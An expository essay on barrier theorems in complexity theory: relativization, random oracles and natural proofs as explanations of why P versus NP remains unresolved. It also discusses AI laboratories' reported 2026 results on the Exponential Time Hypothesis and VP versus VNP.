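# Barrier theorems as explanations of stalled mathematical progress

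## What is a barrier theorem, and what is the P versus NP problem?

A barrier theorem proves that no argument from a defined family of techniques can settle a given question, but it leaves the question itself open. The best-known examples come from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory or circuitry a problem requires, and they all concern the P versus NP problem. In *Complexity Barriers as Independence*, Kolokolova (2016) writes that researchers arrived at these barriers after they tried and failed to prove a statement, tried and failed to prove its negation, and then looked for a reason why. She notes that a pessimist may take a barrier as a sign that the question is intrinsically hard, while an optimist may take it as a guide to approaches nobody has tried yet.

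### P, NP and Sudoku

In the Axios article *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish*, Basu and Sabin (2026) explain P versus NP with a Sudoku puzzle. Solving the puzzle can be painstaking, but checking a completed grid takes seconds. A puzzle with 51 blank cells has 9^51 possible fillings, more than 10^48, and a checker needs to look at only one.

An ordinary Sudoku puzzle has a fixed size, but complexity theorists want to know how the effort of solving a puzzle grows with its size. They therefore study a general version, in which a grid of n² by n² cells is divided into n-by-n blocks, and every row, column and block must contain each of n² symbols once. The problem is to decide whether a partly filled grid can be completed under these rules.

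P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the input's length. NP (for "nondeterministic polynomial time") is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. For Sudoku, the certificate is the completed grid. A "no" doesn't need to have a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem doesn't need a certificate to check the answer. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would mean that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose "yes" answers it can quickly check.

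Trying every certificate always works but takes exponential time. Hartmanis and Stearns proved in the 1960s that some problems solvable in exponential time cannot be solved in polynomial time. NP lies between those two classes, so it must differ from at least one of them, and Kolokolova noted in 2016 that nobody knew which.

Computer scientists define efficiency as polynomial running time for both practical and theoretical reasons. In practice, most of the problems in P that people care about turn out to have linear, quadratic or cubic algorithms. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, a long survey of the problem, acknowledges that an algorithm that takes n^1000 steps is useless and that one that takes 1.0000001^n steps is fast enough for any input a person is likely to have, but he says such algorithms are rare. In theory, polynomials are convenient because they are the smallest class of functions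 that contains the linear ones and is closed under addition, multiplication and composition. An efficient program that calls another efficient program therefore remains efficient, and the choice of machine model stops mattering. That choice does affect exact running times: a Turing machine with one tape needs roughly n² steps to recognize a palindrome, while a machine with two tapes needs about 2n.

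What makes P versus NP a single question, when NP contains so many problems, is NP-completeness. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that satisfiability has this property. An instance of satisfiability is a Boolean formula such as (x OR y) AND (NOT x OR z) AND (NOT y OR NOT z), and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes the whole formula true. (Here x and z true, y false will do.)

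A Sudoku puzzle, for example, can be translated into a formula with one variable for each combination of row, column and digit, or 729 for the ordinary puzzle. Each variable means "this cell holds this digit". The clauses require that each cell holds exactly one digit, that no digit repeats in a row, column or block, and that the printed digits stay where they are. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Cook's proof does the same for every NP problem. It takes the machine that checks certificates and writes the conditions for a legal run that ends in "accept" as one long formula. The formula's length stays polynomial because each step of the machine changes only a small part of its memory.

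A polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would therefore prove that P = NP. So would one for generalized Sudoku, which is also NP-complete, or for finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The Facebook example comes from *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a Computational Complexity post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, who puts the number of these interchangeable problems in the tens of thousands. One of them is deciding whether a mathematical statement has a formal proof of at most n symbols. Aaronson points out that if P = NP and the algorithm were practical, its owner could search mechanically for proofs of the other great open conjectures. However, a proof of P = NP might come with an algorithm far too slow to run.

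### Circuits and lower bounds

An algorithm gives an upper bound on the resources needed to solve a problem, such as time or circuit size. A lower bound is a proof that any method of solving the problem needs at least a certain amount of some resource. P ≠ NP is a lower bound, equivalent to the claim that no polynomial-time algorithm solves satisfiability.

Much of the work on lower bounds deals with circuits instead of programs. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes a function on inputs of one fixed length, and its size is the number of gates. Handling inputs of every length therefore requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. The class P/poly contains the problems solved by circuit families whose size grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

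Every problem in P is also in P/poly. If a Turing machine halts within T(n) steps, its memory at each step can be written as a row of bits, each of which depends on only a few bits in the previous row. A circuit that computes these rows in order has on the order of T(n)² gates, which is polynomial if T(n) is. So if some NP problem needs circuits whose size outgrows every polynomial, that problem is not in P/poly, hence not in P, and P ≠ NP. A result showing that a problem needs circuits this large is called a superpolynomial circuit lower bound.

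Proving that satisfiability has no small circuits would establish more than P ≠ NP. P/poly is larger than P because no single program has to produce all the circuits in a family. It even includes some undecidable problems. If a problem's answer depends only on the length of the input, then for each length a circuit that always outputs "yes" or always outputs "no" is correct, even if no program can work out which. So P ≠ NP could be true even if satisfiability had small circuits, though few researchers expect that. Researchers try to prove the stronger statement because a circuit is a finite, static object that they can analyze gate by gate.

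Most Boolean functions are hard to compute. There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions on n bits and only about 2^(s log s) circuits with s gates (up to a constant factor in the exponent), so for large n almost every function needs a circuit of exponential size. But this counting argument does not identify any particular hard function, and proving P ≠ NP requires showing that some function in NP is hard.

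Fortnow illustrates the difficulty in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) with a nonsensical "algorithm" for finding k mutual friends. It computes the eigenvalues of the friendship table and answers "yes" if, for some primes p and q, the pth and qth eigenvalues differ by more than 1/k. A proof of P ≠ NP must rule out this procedure and infinitely many others that look nothing like a search. One reader objected that Turing also had to rule out infinitely many algorithms when he showed that no program can decide whether programs halt, and his proof is short. Another replied that Turing's theorem sets no time limit. That seems right, and it explains the difficulty better than the eigenvalue example does. The number of algorithms is not the obstacle; the hard part is showing that none of them solves the problem in polynomial time.

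### The form of a barrier theorem

A barrier theorem shows that no argument from a family of techniques T can settle a question S. T is defined by a property that its arguments share, normally one that many successful proofs already have. The theorem's value depends mostly on this definition, because the property must be precise enough to prove a theorem about and common enough among real proofs for the theorem to be useful.

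Number theory offers a miniature. Let S be the question whether

(x² − 2)(x² − 17)(x² − 34) = 0

has a solution in whole numbers. A standard way to show that an equation has none is to choose a modulus m and check that no remainders on division by m satisfy it. The equation x² = 4y + 3 succumbs at once, since squares leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 4. Let T be the family of all such arguments. The equation above has a solution modulo every m. For any prime other than 2 and 17, if neither 2 nor 17 is a square modulo that prime, then their product 34 is. The primes 2 and 17 need a separate check, and textbook results extend the solutions from primes to every modulus. No member of T can therefore show that the equation has no solution. Yet it has none, and one line proves it: x would have to be a square root of 2, 17 or 34, and none of those is a whole number.

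The barriers around P versus NP have the same form but cover much larger families of arguments. The relativization barrier, for instance, covers arguments that stay valid when every machine in them is given the same oracle, an imagined device that answers membership questions about a fixed set in one step. No such argument can prove either P = NP or P ≠ NP. The natural proofs barrier applies only to lower bounds, so it doesn't rule out any proof of P = NP.

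Relativization and algebrization are unconditional theorems, but the natural proofs barrier depends on an unproved assumption that no feasible test can distinguish certain easily computed functions from random ones. Most cryptographers believe this, but if it is false, the barrier would not be established, and widely trusted assumptions do sometimes turn out to be false. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT (satisfiability with three terms to a clause) takes exponential time. Hundreds of papers had built on that hypothesis. The proof had passed a check in Lean, a language for machine-verified mathematics, but outside specialists had not yet examined it. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself refute the assumption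 behind natural proofs.

### Impossibility, independence and plain failure

An impossibility theorem is a proof that a goal cannot be reached by any means, under stated assumptions. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any mathematical statement is true or false, and the work of Gödel, Church, Turing and Post showed that there is none. No better technique can get past that result, but one can still hope to get past a barrier theorem by going outside T, as the one-line answer to the equation does. Impossibility theorems and barrier theorems are easy to confuse in complexity theory because P ≠ NP, if true, is itself an impossibility statement about algorithms for satisfiability, while a barrier theorem is about the proofs of such statements.

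An independence proof shows that a system of axioms can prove neither a statement nor its negation. Gödel and Cohen together did this for the continuum hypothesis and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. No accepted proof does it for P versus NP and ZFC, but Kolokolova shows that all three barriers can be restated as independence results for weaker theories. For relativization she draws on an unpublished manuscript by Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani, who describe the polynomial-time functions only by a set of basic functions and the ways of combining them, without referring to how a machine works internally. Arguments that use only these axioms cannot settle P versus NP, but the axioms are deliberately weak, and mathematicians are free to use more. Hartmanis and Hopcroft constructed an oracle for which the corresponding question is independent of ZFC, but their theorem is about machines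 equipped with that oracle and does not show that the original problem is independent.

Another kind of evidence is the record of failed attempts. Fortnow's June post on Computational Complexity includes both kinds. It says relativization shows that simulation and diagonalization "will not work", while the approaches through circuits, proof complexity and algebraic geometry have "gotten bogged down". The claim about relativization rests on a theorem, but the evidence against the other approaches is mostly their history, although the natural proofs barrier does cover a good part of the work on circuits. Past failures don't guarantee that the next attempt will fail. Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, stayed open for 47 years until Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day in November 2026.

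### From 1971 to December 2026

The main dates are few.

- 1971: Cook states the problem and proves that satisfiability is NP-complete. Leonid Levin arrives at very similar ideas independently and publishes them in 1973.
- 1975: Baker, Gill and Solovay prove the relativization barrier.
- 1994: Razborov and Rudich present the natural proofs barrier (the journal version followed in 1997).
- 2008: Aaronson and Wigderson present algebrization, which extends relativization to certain arguments that turn Boolean formulas into polynomials.

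As of early December 2026, P versus NP remains open. In a 3 December post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow calls it the biggest open problem in mathematics. He believes that P ≠ NP but sees no good approach to proving it, and he does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine".

Scott Aaronson, who wrote the 2017 survey, has moved the other way. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says his confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then rose to 96% with the VP ≠ VNP proofs. A day later, Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he felt "in my bones" that a proof was not far off. This well-informed feeling was prompted by another OpenAI paper, which gave a lower bound for matrix multiplication, a challenge he had never expected to be much easier than P ≠ NP. Fortnow, meanwhile,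 has lost one reason for his pessimism. In June he complained that he could not get an AI system to produce a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P, but by November the laboratories were publishing Lean-checked proofs of major conjectures in neighbouring fields. His main point, that nobody has a viable approach, does not depend on that complaint.

The November results also call for caution. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation for its VP ≠ VNP proof: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Lean verifies that the conclusion follows from the formal statements in the file, but people still have to confirm that those statements mean what the paper claims. Anthropic's paper explicitly leaves P versus NP unresolved.

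There are also rumours of unpublished work. Aaronson is "virtually certain", based on several sources he trusts, that AI laboratories are holding back cryptographic results, but he is much less sure what they are and declines to share specifics. Basu and Sabin note that no AI system has publicly shown that it can break widely used encryption. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Inference, 2026) claims that P = NP, on a web page made to look like a preprint server's listing but hosted elsewhere. It is dated 24 November, nine days before Fortnow described the problem as open.

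## Why can't diagonalization settle P versus NP?

Diagonalization constructs a problem that no machine on a given list solves. An infinite table lists the machines down the side and the inputs across the top, and each cell holds one machine's answer to one input. Reversing the answers along the diagonal defines a new problem that disagrees with the first machine on the first input, with the second machine on the second input, and so on, so no machine on the list solves it. Turing used this idea to show that no program can decide whether any given program halts. Hartmanis and Stearns adapted it in the 1960s to machines with a time limit, which made it the obvious method to try on P versus NP.

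### The time hierarchy theorem

Hartmanis and Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that machines with more time can solve more problems. For example, some problems have algorithms that take on the order of n^100 steps but none that take on the order of n^99. A special case is that P differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Aaronson proves this case with a problem L: given a program M, an input x and a row of n zeros, does M halt on x within 2^n steps?

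1. L is in EXP, because a machine can run M on x for 2^n steps and see what happens.
2. Suppose L is also in P. Then some program F solves it in polynomial time.
3. Use F to build a program D. Given a program M and n zeros, D calls F to find out whether M halts within 2^n steps on that same input (M and n zeros). If F answers yes, D loops forever. If F answers no, D halts.
4. Run D on its own text and n zeros. If D loops forever, F must have answered that D halts, which is wrong.
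5. If D halts, F must have answered that D does not halt within 2^n steps. But D takes only polynomial time to call F and halt, which is less than 2^n for large n, so F is wrong again. (If D takes n³ steps, this happens from n = 10 onwards, where n³ is 1,000 and 2^n is 1,024.)

So F cannot exist, and L is in EXP but not in P.

The same plan is hard to apply to NP. It works for EXP because 2^n steps are eventually enough to simulate any polynomial-time machine. A machine that checks certificates for an NP problem has one fixed polynomial limit, say n^5, so it can't simply simulate a machine that takes n^6 steps. A proof of P ≠ NP by diagonalization would need some way to use the certificate in place of the missing steps.

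### Why the proof survives an oracle

A machine with an oracle for a set O can write a string on an extra tape and learn in one step whether the string is in O. P^O is the class of problems that machines with this oracle can solve in polynomial time, and NP^O is the class of problems whose certificates they can check in polynomial time. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can solve that problem in one query, though no ordinary machine can solve it at all.

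Now give every machine in the proof the same oracle O.

| Line of the proof | What happens with oracle O |
|---|---|
| A machine runs M for 2^n steps. | M may query O. The simulating machine makes the same query to its own oracle and continues with the answer. |
| F solves L in polynomial time. | F may query O too. This is still only an assumption for the proof to refute. |
| D calls F. | D has the oracle, so it can carry out F's queries. |
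| D runs on its own text. | The text remains finite. It contains instructions to query the oracle, but not the oracle's contents. |
| D takes fewer than 2^n steps for large n. | A query costs one step, and the arithmetic is the same. |

The proof therefore relativizes, meaning that it shows P^O ≠ EXP^O for every oracle O. A relativizing proof of P ≠ NP would likewise show that P^O ≠ NP^O for every O, so a single oracle that makes the two classes equal rules out all such proofs. Similarly, a single oracle that separates them rules out all relativizing proofs of P = NP. Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed both oracles in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (1975).

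### An oracle that makes P and NP equal

PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is one in PSPACE to which every other problem in PSPACE translates in polynomial time. The standard example is deciding whether a Boolean formula with alternating quantifiers is true: for every x there is a y such that for every z, and so on. (Questions about winning strategies have this form, since I need a reply to every move you make.)

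Let A be the set of true formulas of this kind. *Formal Barriers to Proving P ≠ NP* (2019) sets out the proof as a chain:

PSPACE ⊆ P^A ⊆ NP^A ⊆ NPSPACE = PSPACE

- PSPACE ⊆ P^A, because a machine can translate any PSPACE problem into a quantified formula and query A once.
- P^A ⊆ NP^A, because a machine that solves a problem can ignore the certificate.
- NP^A ⊆ NPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory by machines that may guess. Such a machine guesses the certificate and runs the check. Whenever the check calls for a query to A, the machine works out the answer itself, which takes only polynomial memory.
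- NPSPACE = PSPACE by Savitch's theorem of 1970, which shows that guessing adds nothing when the limit is polynomial memory.

The chain begins and ends with the same class, so all the classes in it are equal, and P^A = NP^A. Savitch's theorem is convenient here but not really necessary, because a machine that can't guess can try the certificates one after another, erasing its work each time. That may take exponential time but never more than polynomial memory, and one query to A can replace a whole polynomial-memory computation.

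### An oracle that separates them

The other half takes more work. For any set B of strings of 0s and 1s, let L(B) be the problem of deciding, given a row of n zeros, whether B contains a string of length n. L(B) is in NP^B for every B, because any string of length n in B is a certificate that can be checked with one query.

Without a certificate, a machine seems to have to search. Baker and his coauthors chose B so that they could prove this. They listed all the polynomial-time oracle machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, each with its time limit. They then started with B empty and built it in stages, so that stage i made Mᵢ give a wrong answer at some input length.

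Suppose Mᵢ is limited to n³ steps and stage i deals with length 20. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 strings of that length, and Mᵢ can query at most 20³ = 8,000 of them. Stage i runs Mᵢ on 20 zeros, answering yes to its queries about strings that earlier stages put into B and no to all others.

If Mᵢ outputs yes, meaning that B contains a string of length 20, we add no string of that length to B, so Mᵢ is wrong. If Mᵢ outputs no, we add one of the at least 1,040,576 strings of length 20 that it did not query. Because Mᵢ never queried the new string, its run is unchanged and it still outputs no, which is now wrong.

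Later stages must not change this result. In 8,000 steps, Mᵢ can write a query of at most 8,000 symbols, so the next stage uses strings of at least 8,001 symbols, which Mᵢ cannot query. The length must also be large enough for the number of strings of that length to exceed the next machine's time limit. After all the stages, every polynomial-time machine gives a wrong answer for L(B) at some length, so L(B) is not in P^B, although it is in NP^B.

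The construction is itself a diagonalization, and it assumes nothing about whether P equals NP. Baker and colleagues made both of their oracles computable, so a program could carry out the stages and list B's strings, but it would take too long to help a polynomial-time machine.

### What the two oracles rule out

Oracle A rules out a relativizing proof that P ≠ NP, and oracle B rules out one that P = NP. The original claim was fairly modest: *Relativization*, a retrospective written in the early 1990s by Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues, quotes the 1975 paper as saying that it "seems unlikely that ordinary diagonalization methods are adequate". The 1975 paper also expressed doubt that there was a general method for simulating guessing machines in polynomial time, since such a method ought to work with oracles too.

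Over the next decade, complexity theorists found conflicting oracles for most of their other open questions and grew more pessimistic. In 1984 John Hopcroft wrote in *Scientific American* that nobody had solved any problem with conflicting relativizations, and that people generally took this as evidence that the solutions were "beyond the current state of mathematics". Researchers solved such a problem in December 1989, with the first of the results that led to IP = PSPACE, a theorem that does not relativize.

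Hartmanis and Hopcroft had earlier used the two oracles to prove an independence result for ZFC. As Kolokolova describes the construction, they define an oracle C through a machine that searches the proofs of ZFC in order. If the machine finds a proof that P^C = NP^C, C agrees with B from that point on, and if it finds a proof that P^C ≠ NP^C, C agrees with A instead. Either proof would make its own conclusion false, so if ZFC is consistent, neither exists, the search finds nothing, and C is empty. A machine with an empty oracle is an ordinary machine, so the question about C is then equivalent to P versus NP. But the result doesn't show that P versus NP itself is independent, because ZFC cannot prove that C is empty without in effect proving its own consistency.

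### Relativizing proofs as proofs from axioms

The Baker–Gill–Solovay theorem is about two oracles, whereas the barrier is about proofs, and "a proof that stays valid with any oracle" is a loose description of a proof. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani's axioms for polynomial-time functions make it exact, and Kolokolova lists all five:

- The class contains some basic functions, including addition, subtraction, multiplication, the length of a number in bits, and each individual bit. It also contains a "smash" function, 2^(|x|²), whose output is about as long as the square of the input's length |x|.
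- Composing or pairing two functions in the class gives another function in the class.
- So does a restricted kind of recursion, which computes f(x, k) from f(x, k/2), rounding down, and so uses up k one bit at a time. The output's length must stay below a fixed polynomial.
- Every function in the class has output of polynomial length.
- The class contains a universal function U(i, t, x), which gives the value of the i-th function at x when the time bound t is large enough.

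Alan Cobham proved in the 1960s that the polynomial-time functions are the smallest class satisfying the first three conditions. The axioms don't require the class to be the smallest, so they also hold for larger classes, namely the functions that machines with a given oracle compute in polynomial time. No other classes satisfy the axioms, at least if the numbers are the ordinary ones. For any class that satisfies all five, polynomial-time machines compute exactly the functions in the class when given an oracle that supplies the bits of U one at a time.

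So the classes that satisfy the axioms are exactly those that come from oracles. The oracle A gives one where P = NP, and B gives one where P ≠ NP, so the axioms can prove neither, though they do prove the time hierarchy theorem. The theory also includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and Kolokolova notes that one can substitute something as strong as a proof's combinatorics requires. Stronger mathematics about numbers would therefore not help, because a relativizing proof lacks information about how computation works inside the machine. Cook used one such fact, that each step changes only a small part of the memory, to turn a computation into a formula.

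A later paper, *Affine Relativization*, shows that any proof that a statement relativizes is essentially a relativizing proof of the statement itself.

### How should a machine consult its oracle?

An oracle can only be added to machines, although the notation P^B suggests adding it to a class of problems. Hartmanis and colleagues stress the difference because the rules for making queries can decide the outcome. In the construction of B, a machine limited to n³ steps makes at most 8,000 queries at length 20, while a guessing machine makes 1,048,576 across all its possible guesses. The separation depends on this imbalance, so it may reflect the rules of access more than any real difference between solving and checking.

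Ronald Book, Timothy Long and Alan Selman tested this idea in 1984 by limiting a guessing machine to polynomially many queries across all its guesses combined, since an ordinary machine can make only polynomially many. If any oracle separated P from NP under this limit, P ≠ NP would also hold without an oracle. Nobody can therefore produce conflicting oracles under this limit without settling the question.

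This is a good objection to treating B as evidence that P ≠ NP, but a much weaker one to the barrier. As Fortnow explains in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), an oracle built under one access rule excludes the techniques that relativize under that rule. The time hierarchy proof relativizes under the ordinary rule, as do a great many other proofs.

The rule for oracle queries can also decide whether other results relativize. A Turing machine that takes more than linear time can be sped up by any constant factor by packing several symbols into each cell of its tape. Shlomo Moran noticed in 1981 that this theorem fails with an oracle, since the machine still has to write out its queries in full. The theorem holds again if the machine may submit compressed queries. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani proposed that the interactive-proof results fail to relativize because of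 "local checkability", which means that one can verify an NP certificate with many separate checks, each taking only logarithmic time. A check that short can't write a long query, so local checkability fails with an ordinary oracle tape. Fortnow let the checker query a string already written in the certificate by marking its beginning and end, and local checkability then held for every oracle. He concluded that the explanation must lie in the algebra used in the interactive-proof results.

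A more troublesome example is the 1977 proof by Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant that machines with f(n) cells of memory can solve problems that no machine can solve in f(n) steps. They simulated any f(n)-step machine using only f(n)/log f(n) memory, then applied the diagonal argument for memory. Hartmanis and colleagues construct an oracle for which the theorem is false, although they describe the proof's technique as "essentially simulation and diagonalization". The simulation saves memory by storing only the parts of the tape it currently needs and recomputing the rest. This works because each step depends on a few symbols near the machine's heads, whereas an oracle's answer can depend on an entire long string. In 1983 Paul, Pippenger, Szemerédi and Trotter extended these methods to prove that linear time with guessing is more powerful than linear time without it. The result resembles P ≠ NP,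 but the argument relies heavily on the time limit being linear.

The theorem excludes diagonalization combined with simulations that treat machines as black boxes, but not every proof that contains a diagonal argument. Fortnow's claim in June 2026 that simulation and diagonalization "will not work" is therefore slightly too strong.

### The random oracle hypothesis

Conflicting oracles don't show whether P equals NP. In 1981 Charles Bennett and John Gill still tried to get evidence from oracles, by choosing them at random. A separate fair coin toss decides whether each string belongs to the oracle, so no one has planted structure in it to get a particular result. Bennett and Gill proved that P^R ≠ NP^R with probability 1 for a random oracle R.

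Aaronson gives a simple problem that separates P from NP relative to a random oracle: decide whether the first 2^n bits of the oracle's answers contain a run of n consecutive 1s. At n = 20, a run could start in about a million places, each with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, so we expect about one run. A machine given the run's position as a certificate can check it with 20 queries, but a machine without the certificate has to search.

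Virtually every statement about complexity classes holds with probability either 0 or 1 for a random oracle. Bennett and Gill's random oracle hypothesis was that the statements that hold with probability 1 are exactly those that are true without an oracle. If it were correct, their theorem would have settled P versus NP in 1981. The hypothesis seemed plausible, partly because the statements that hold with probability 1 were mostly ones complexity theorists already believed, and partly because a good pseudorandom generator should be able to replace a random oracle.

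Stuart Kurtz found counterexamples almost at once, but they were easy to dismiss. One gave the random oracle to only some of the machines in a statement. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992; journal version 1994) presents a much more natural counterexample, which two groups had found independently in 1990. The paper proves that IP and PSPACE, which are equal without an oracle, differ with probability 1 for a random oracle. IP contains the problems for which a randomized polynomial-time verifier can be convinced of a "yes" by questioning a prover that has unlimited power but may lie.

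Their proof uses the question of whether the oracle contains an odd number of strings of length n. A machine with polynomial memory can answer it by going through all the strings and keeping track of odd or even, but a verifier can query only a few of them. At length 20, with 8,000 queries spread over 1,048,576 strings, it queries the average string with a probability below 0.8%. Adding or removing a string that the verifier rarely queries changes the correct answer, so the verifier's probability of accepting would have to move from above 2/3 to below 1/3, or the other way. It can't move that far if the verifier queries the string less than a third of the time, even with the best possible prover. The verifier is therefore wrong for one oracle in nearly every pair that differs by a single string of that length, and for more than a third of all oracles at that length. When the argument is repeated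 at i lengths spaced far enough apart, the chance that the verifier is right at all of them is at most (2/3)^i, which tends to zero.

Chang and colleagues then strengthened the case against the hypothesis. They defined a class called IPP, in which the verifier only needs to accept with probability above 1/2 when the answer is yes and below 1/2 when it is no. IPP equals PSPACE relative to every oracle. Without an oracle, IP and IPP both equal PSPACE, but a random oracle separates only IP from PSPACE.

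Fortnow argues that nobody should ever have believed the hypothesis. A random oracle contains an enormous amount of information, and one fixes the oracle before designing a problem to exploit it. The ordinary world corresponds to an empty oracle, which contains no information. I find this convincing, and it also applies to Bennett and Gill's result about P and NP. That result implies only that some oracle separates the two classes, which Baker, Gill and Solovay had already shown.

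Oracle results are still useful for ruling out proofs, which was their original purpose. Allender (1990), in *Oracles versus proof techniques that do not relativize*, defended many of them as informative soon after the interactive-proof results appeared, but *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* (2020) says that such barriers "nowadays are not considered so strong" because techniques that avoid them exist. They are certainly weaker as predictions than they were in 1984, but an argument that relativizes still fails, and Aaronson warns that inventing a non-relativizing argument is harder than it sounds. The restriction also extends to circuits. Wilson constructed an oracle relative to which every problem in NP has linear-size circuits, provided that the circuits may contain gates that query the oracle. A proof that some NP problem needs circuits of more than linear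 size must therefore use a property of ordinary gates that fails once oracle gates are allowed.

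## Why do the known circuit lower bounds stop short of general circuits?

A relativizing proof treats machines as black boxes, whereas a proof about circuits can analyze them gate by gate. In the 1980s, complexity theorists used this approach to prove strong lower bounds for several restricted kinds of circuit, but they made almost no progress on general circuits. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich proposed an explanation. They observed that nearly all the successful proofs contained, explicitly or implicitly, a fast test for hard functions. They then proved that a test good enough for general circuits would break pseudorandom functions, which most cryptographers believe to be secure.

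### The lower bounds of the 1980s

| Circuits allowed | Function | Least number of gates | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth d, AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Parity: is the number of 1s odd? | 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) | Håstad, 1986 |
| The same, plus gates that count modulo a prime p | Counting modulo another prime q | 2^(c·n^(1/(2d))) | Razborov and Smolensky, 1987 |
| Any depth, but no NOT gates | Clique in a graph with n vertices | n^(c·log n), later 2^(c·(n/log n)^(1/3)) | Razborov, 1985; Alon and Boppana, 1987 |
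| Any depth, any gates with two inputs | An explicit function in P | about 3n | Blum, 1984 |

(In each row c is some positive constant, which may depend on d, p and q. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.)

The last row is the one that matters for P versus NP, and by 2022 researchers had raised its 3 only to 3.1.

At depth 2, an OR of ANDs needs 2^(n−1) ANDs to compute parity, or 524,288 for 20 inputs, because an AND that ignores any input accepts some strings with an odd number of 1s and some with an even number. For greater depths, Johan Håstad fixed most of the inputs to random values. He proved that an OR of small ANDs then almost certainly becomes equivalent to an AND of small ORs, and vice versa, so two neighbouring layers merge into one. After enough rounds of this, the circuit's output is constant although some inputs are still free. Parity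 never becomes constant while an input is free, so the circuit was not computing parity.

A gate that counts modulo 3 resists this method for the same reason that parity does. Razborov and Roman Smolensky replaced gates with polynomials over the integers modulo 3. Their polynomial for an OR adds up a random subset of the inputs modulo 3 and squares the result. If all the inputs are 0, this gives 0, and otherwise it gives 1 at least half the time. Combining t of these polynomials reduces the error to 2^(−t) and raises the degree to 2t. A counting gate needs only degree 2. A circuit of depth d therefore agrees with a polynomial of degree about (2t)^d on most inputs. No polynomial of low degree approximates parity well, so small circuits of this kind can't compute it.

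Clique is NP-complete, so Razborov's 1985 bound would prove P ≠ NP if NOT gates never greatly reduced circuit size. But they do for perfect matching, the problem of pairing off all the vertices of a graph along its edges. Razborov proved the same n^(c·log n) bound for this problem on circuits without NOT gates, and Jack Edmonds had published a polynomial-time algorithm for it in 1965.

### What makes a property natural

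Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, a draft of their textbook, treat a lower bound proof as a way of finding a property that hard functions have and easy functions lack. The input to any test of such a property is the function's truth table, which lists its 2^n values. They call a property natural, and useful against P/poly, if it meets three conditions:

- **Constructive:** an algorithm can decide from the truth table whether a function has the property in 2^(O(n)) time, which is polynomial in the length of the table.
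- **Large:** at least one in 2^n of all Boolean functions on n bits have the property.
- **Useful:** no function with the property has polynomial-size circuits. (To be concrete, each needs at least n^(log n) gates.)

A proof that a function is hard counts as natural if it works by showing that the function has such a property. The definition for restricted circuits is the same, with a smaller class in place of P/poly.

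Håstad's proof supplies a natural property useful against constant-depth circuits. A function has the property if fixing all but n^ε of its inputs never makes it constant, for a suitable ε between 0 and 1. The property is constructive because each input is 0, 1 or free, which leaves at most 3^n cases to check. It is useful because every small constant-depth circuit becomes constant in at least one of these cases. It is also large, because a random function almost always has it. For example, if n is 20 and six inputs stay free, there are 38,760 ways to choose the six and 16,384 ways to fix the others, or about 635 million cases. In each case, a random function is constant on the 64 settings of the free inputs with probability 2^(−63), so the chance that it lacks the property is less than one in ten billion.

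Razborov and Rudich found a natural version of the Razborov–Smolensky proof, which isn't natural as it stands. Let L be the space of polynomials over the integers modulo 3 with degree below n/2, which has about half the dimension of the space of all functions. A function f has the property if the sums fg + h, with g and h in L, form a space with at least three quarters of the full dimension. Parity has the property because, when the inputs are written as 1 and −1, it is the product of all the variables. Multiplying by it turns a term of degree k into one of degree n − k, so the low-degree terms produce the high-degree ones. Polynomials of low degree lack the property because multiplying by them barely enlarges L. Most random functions have it, and computing a dimension is routine linear algebra.

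Largeness may look like an odd thing to require, since a proof about clique needs to say nothing about random functions. Arora and Barak explain how it slips in. Suppose that μ measures how complicated a function is. It is at most 1 for a single variable or its negation, and μ(f AND g) and μ(f OR g) are both at most μ(f) + μ(g). By induction, μ(f) is a lower bound on the size of any formula for f (a formula is a circuit in which each gate feeds only one other). Now suppose that μ(f) is at least c. For any function g, let h be the function that is 1 where f and g differ. Then

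f = (g AND NOT h) OR (NOT g AND h),

so μ(f) is at most the sum of the measures of g, NOT g, h and NOT h. When g is random, each of the four is a random function. If more than three quarters of all functions had measure below c/4, some choice of g would put all four below c/4, and μ(f) would be below c. So at least a quarter of all functions have measure c/4 or more.

Lipton's (2009) blog post *Who's Afraid of Natural Proofs?* calls this a drag-along principle and compares it to a proof that one number is prime which must also prove that many unrelated numbers are prime. Several readers objected that most functions are hard anyway, so proving that again adds no difficulty. They were right about the lemma, because proving that other functions are hard is a problem only when a computer can also recognise them.

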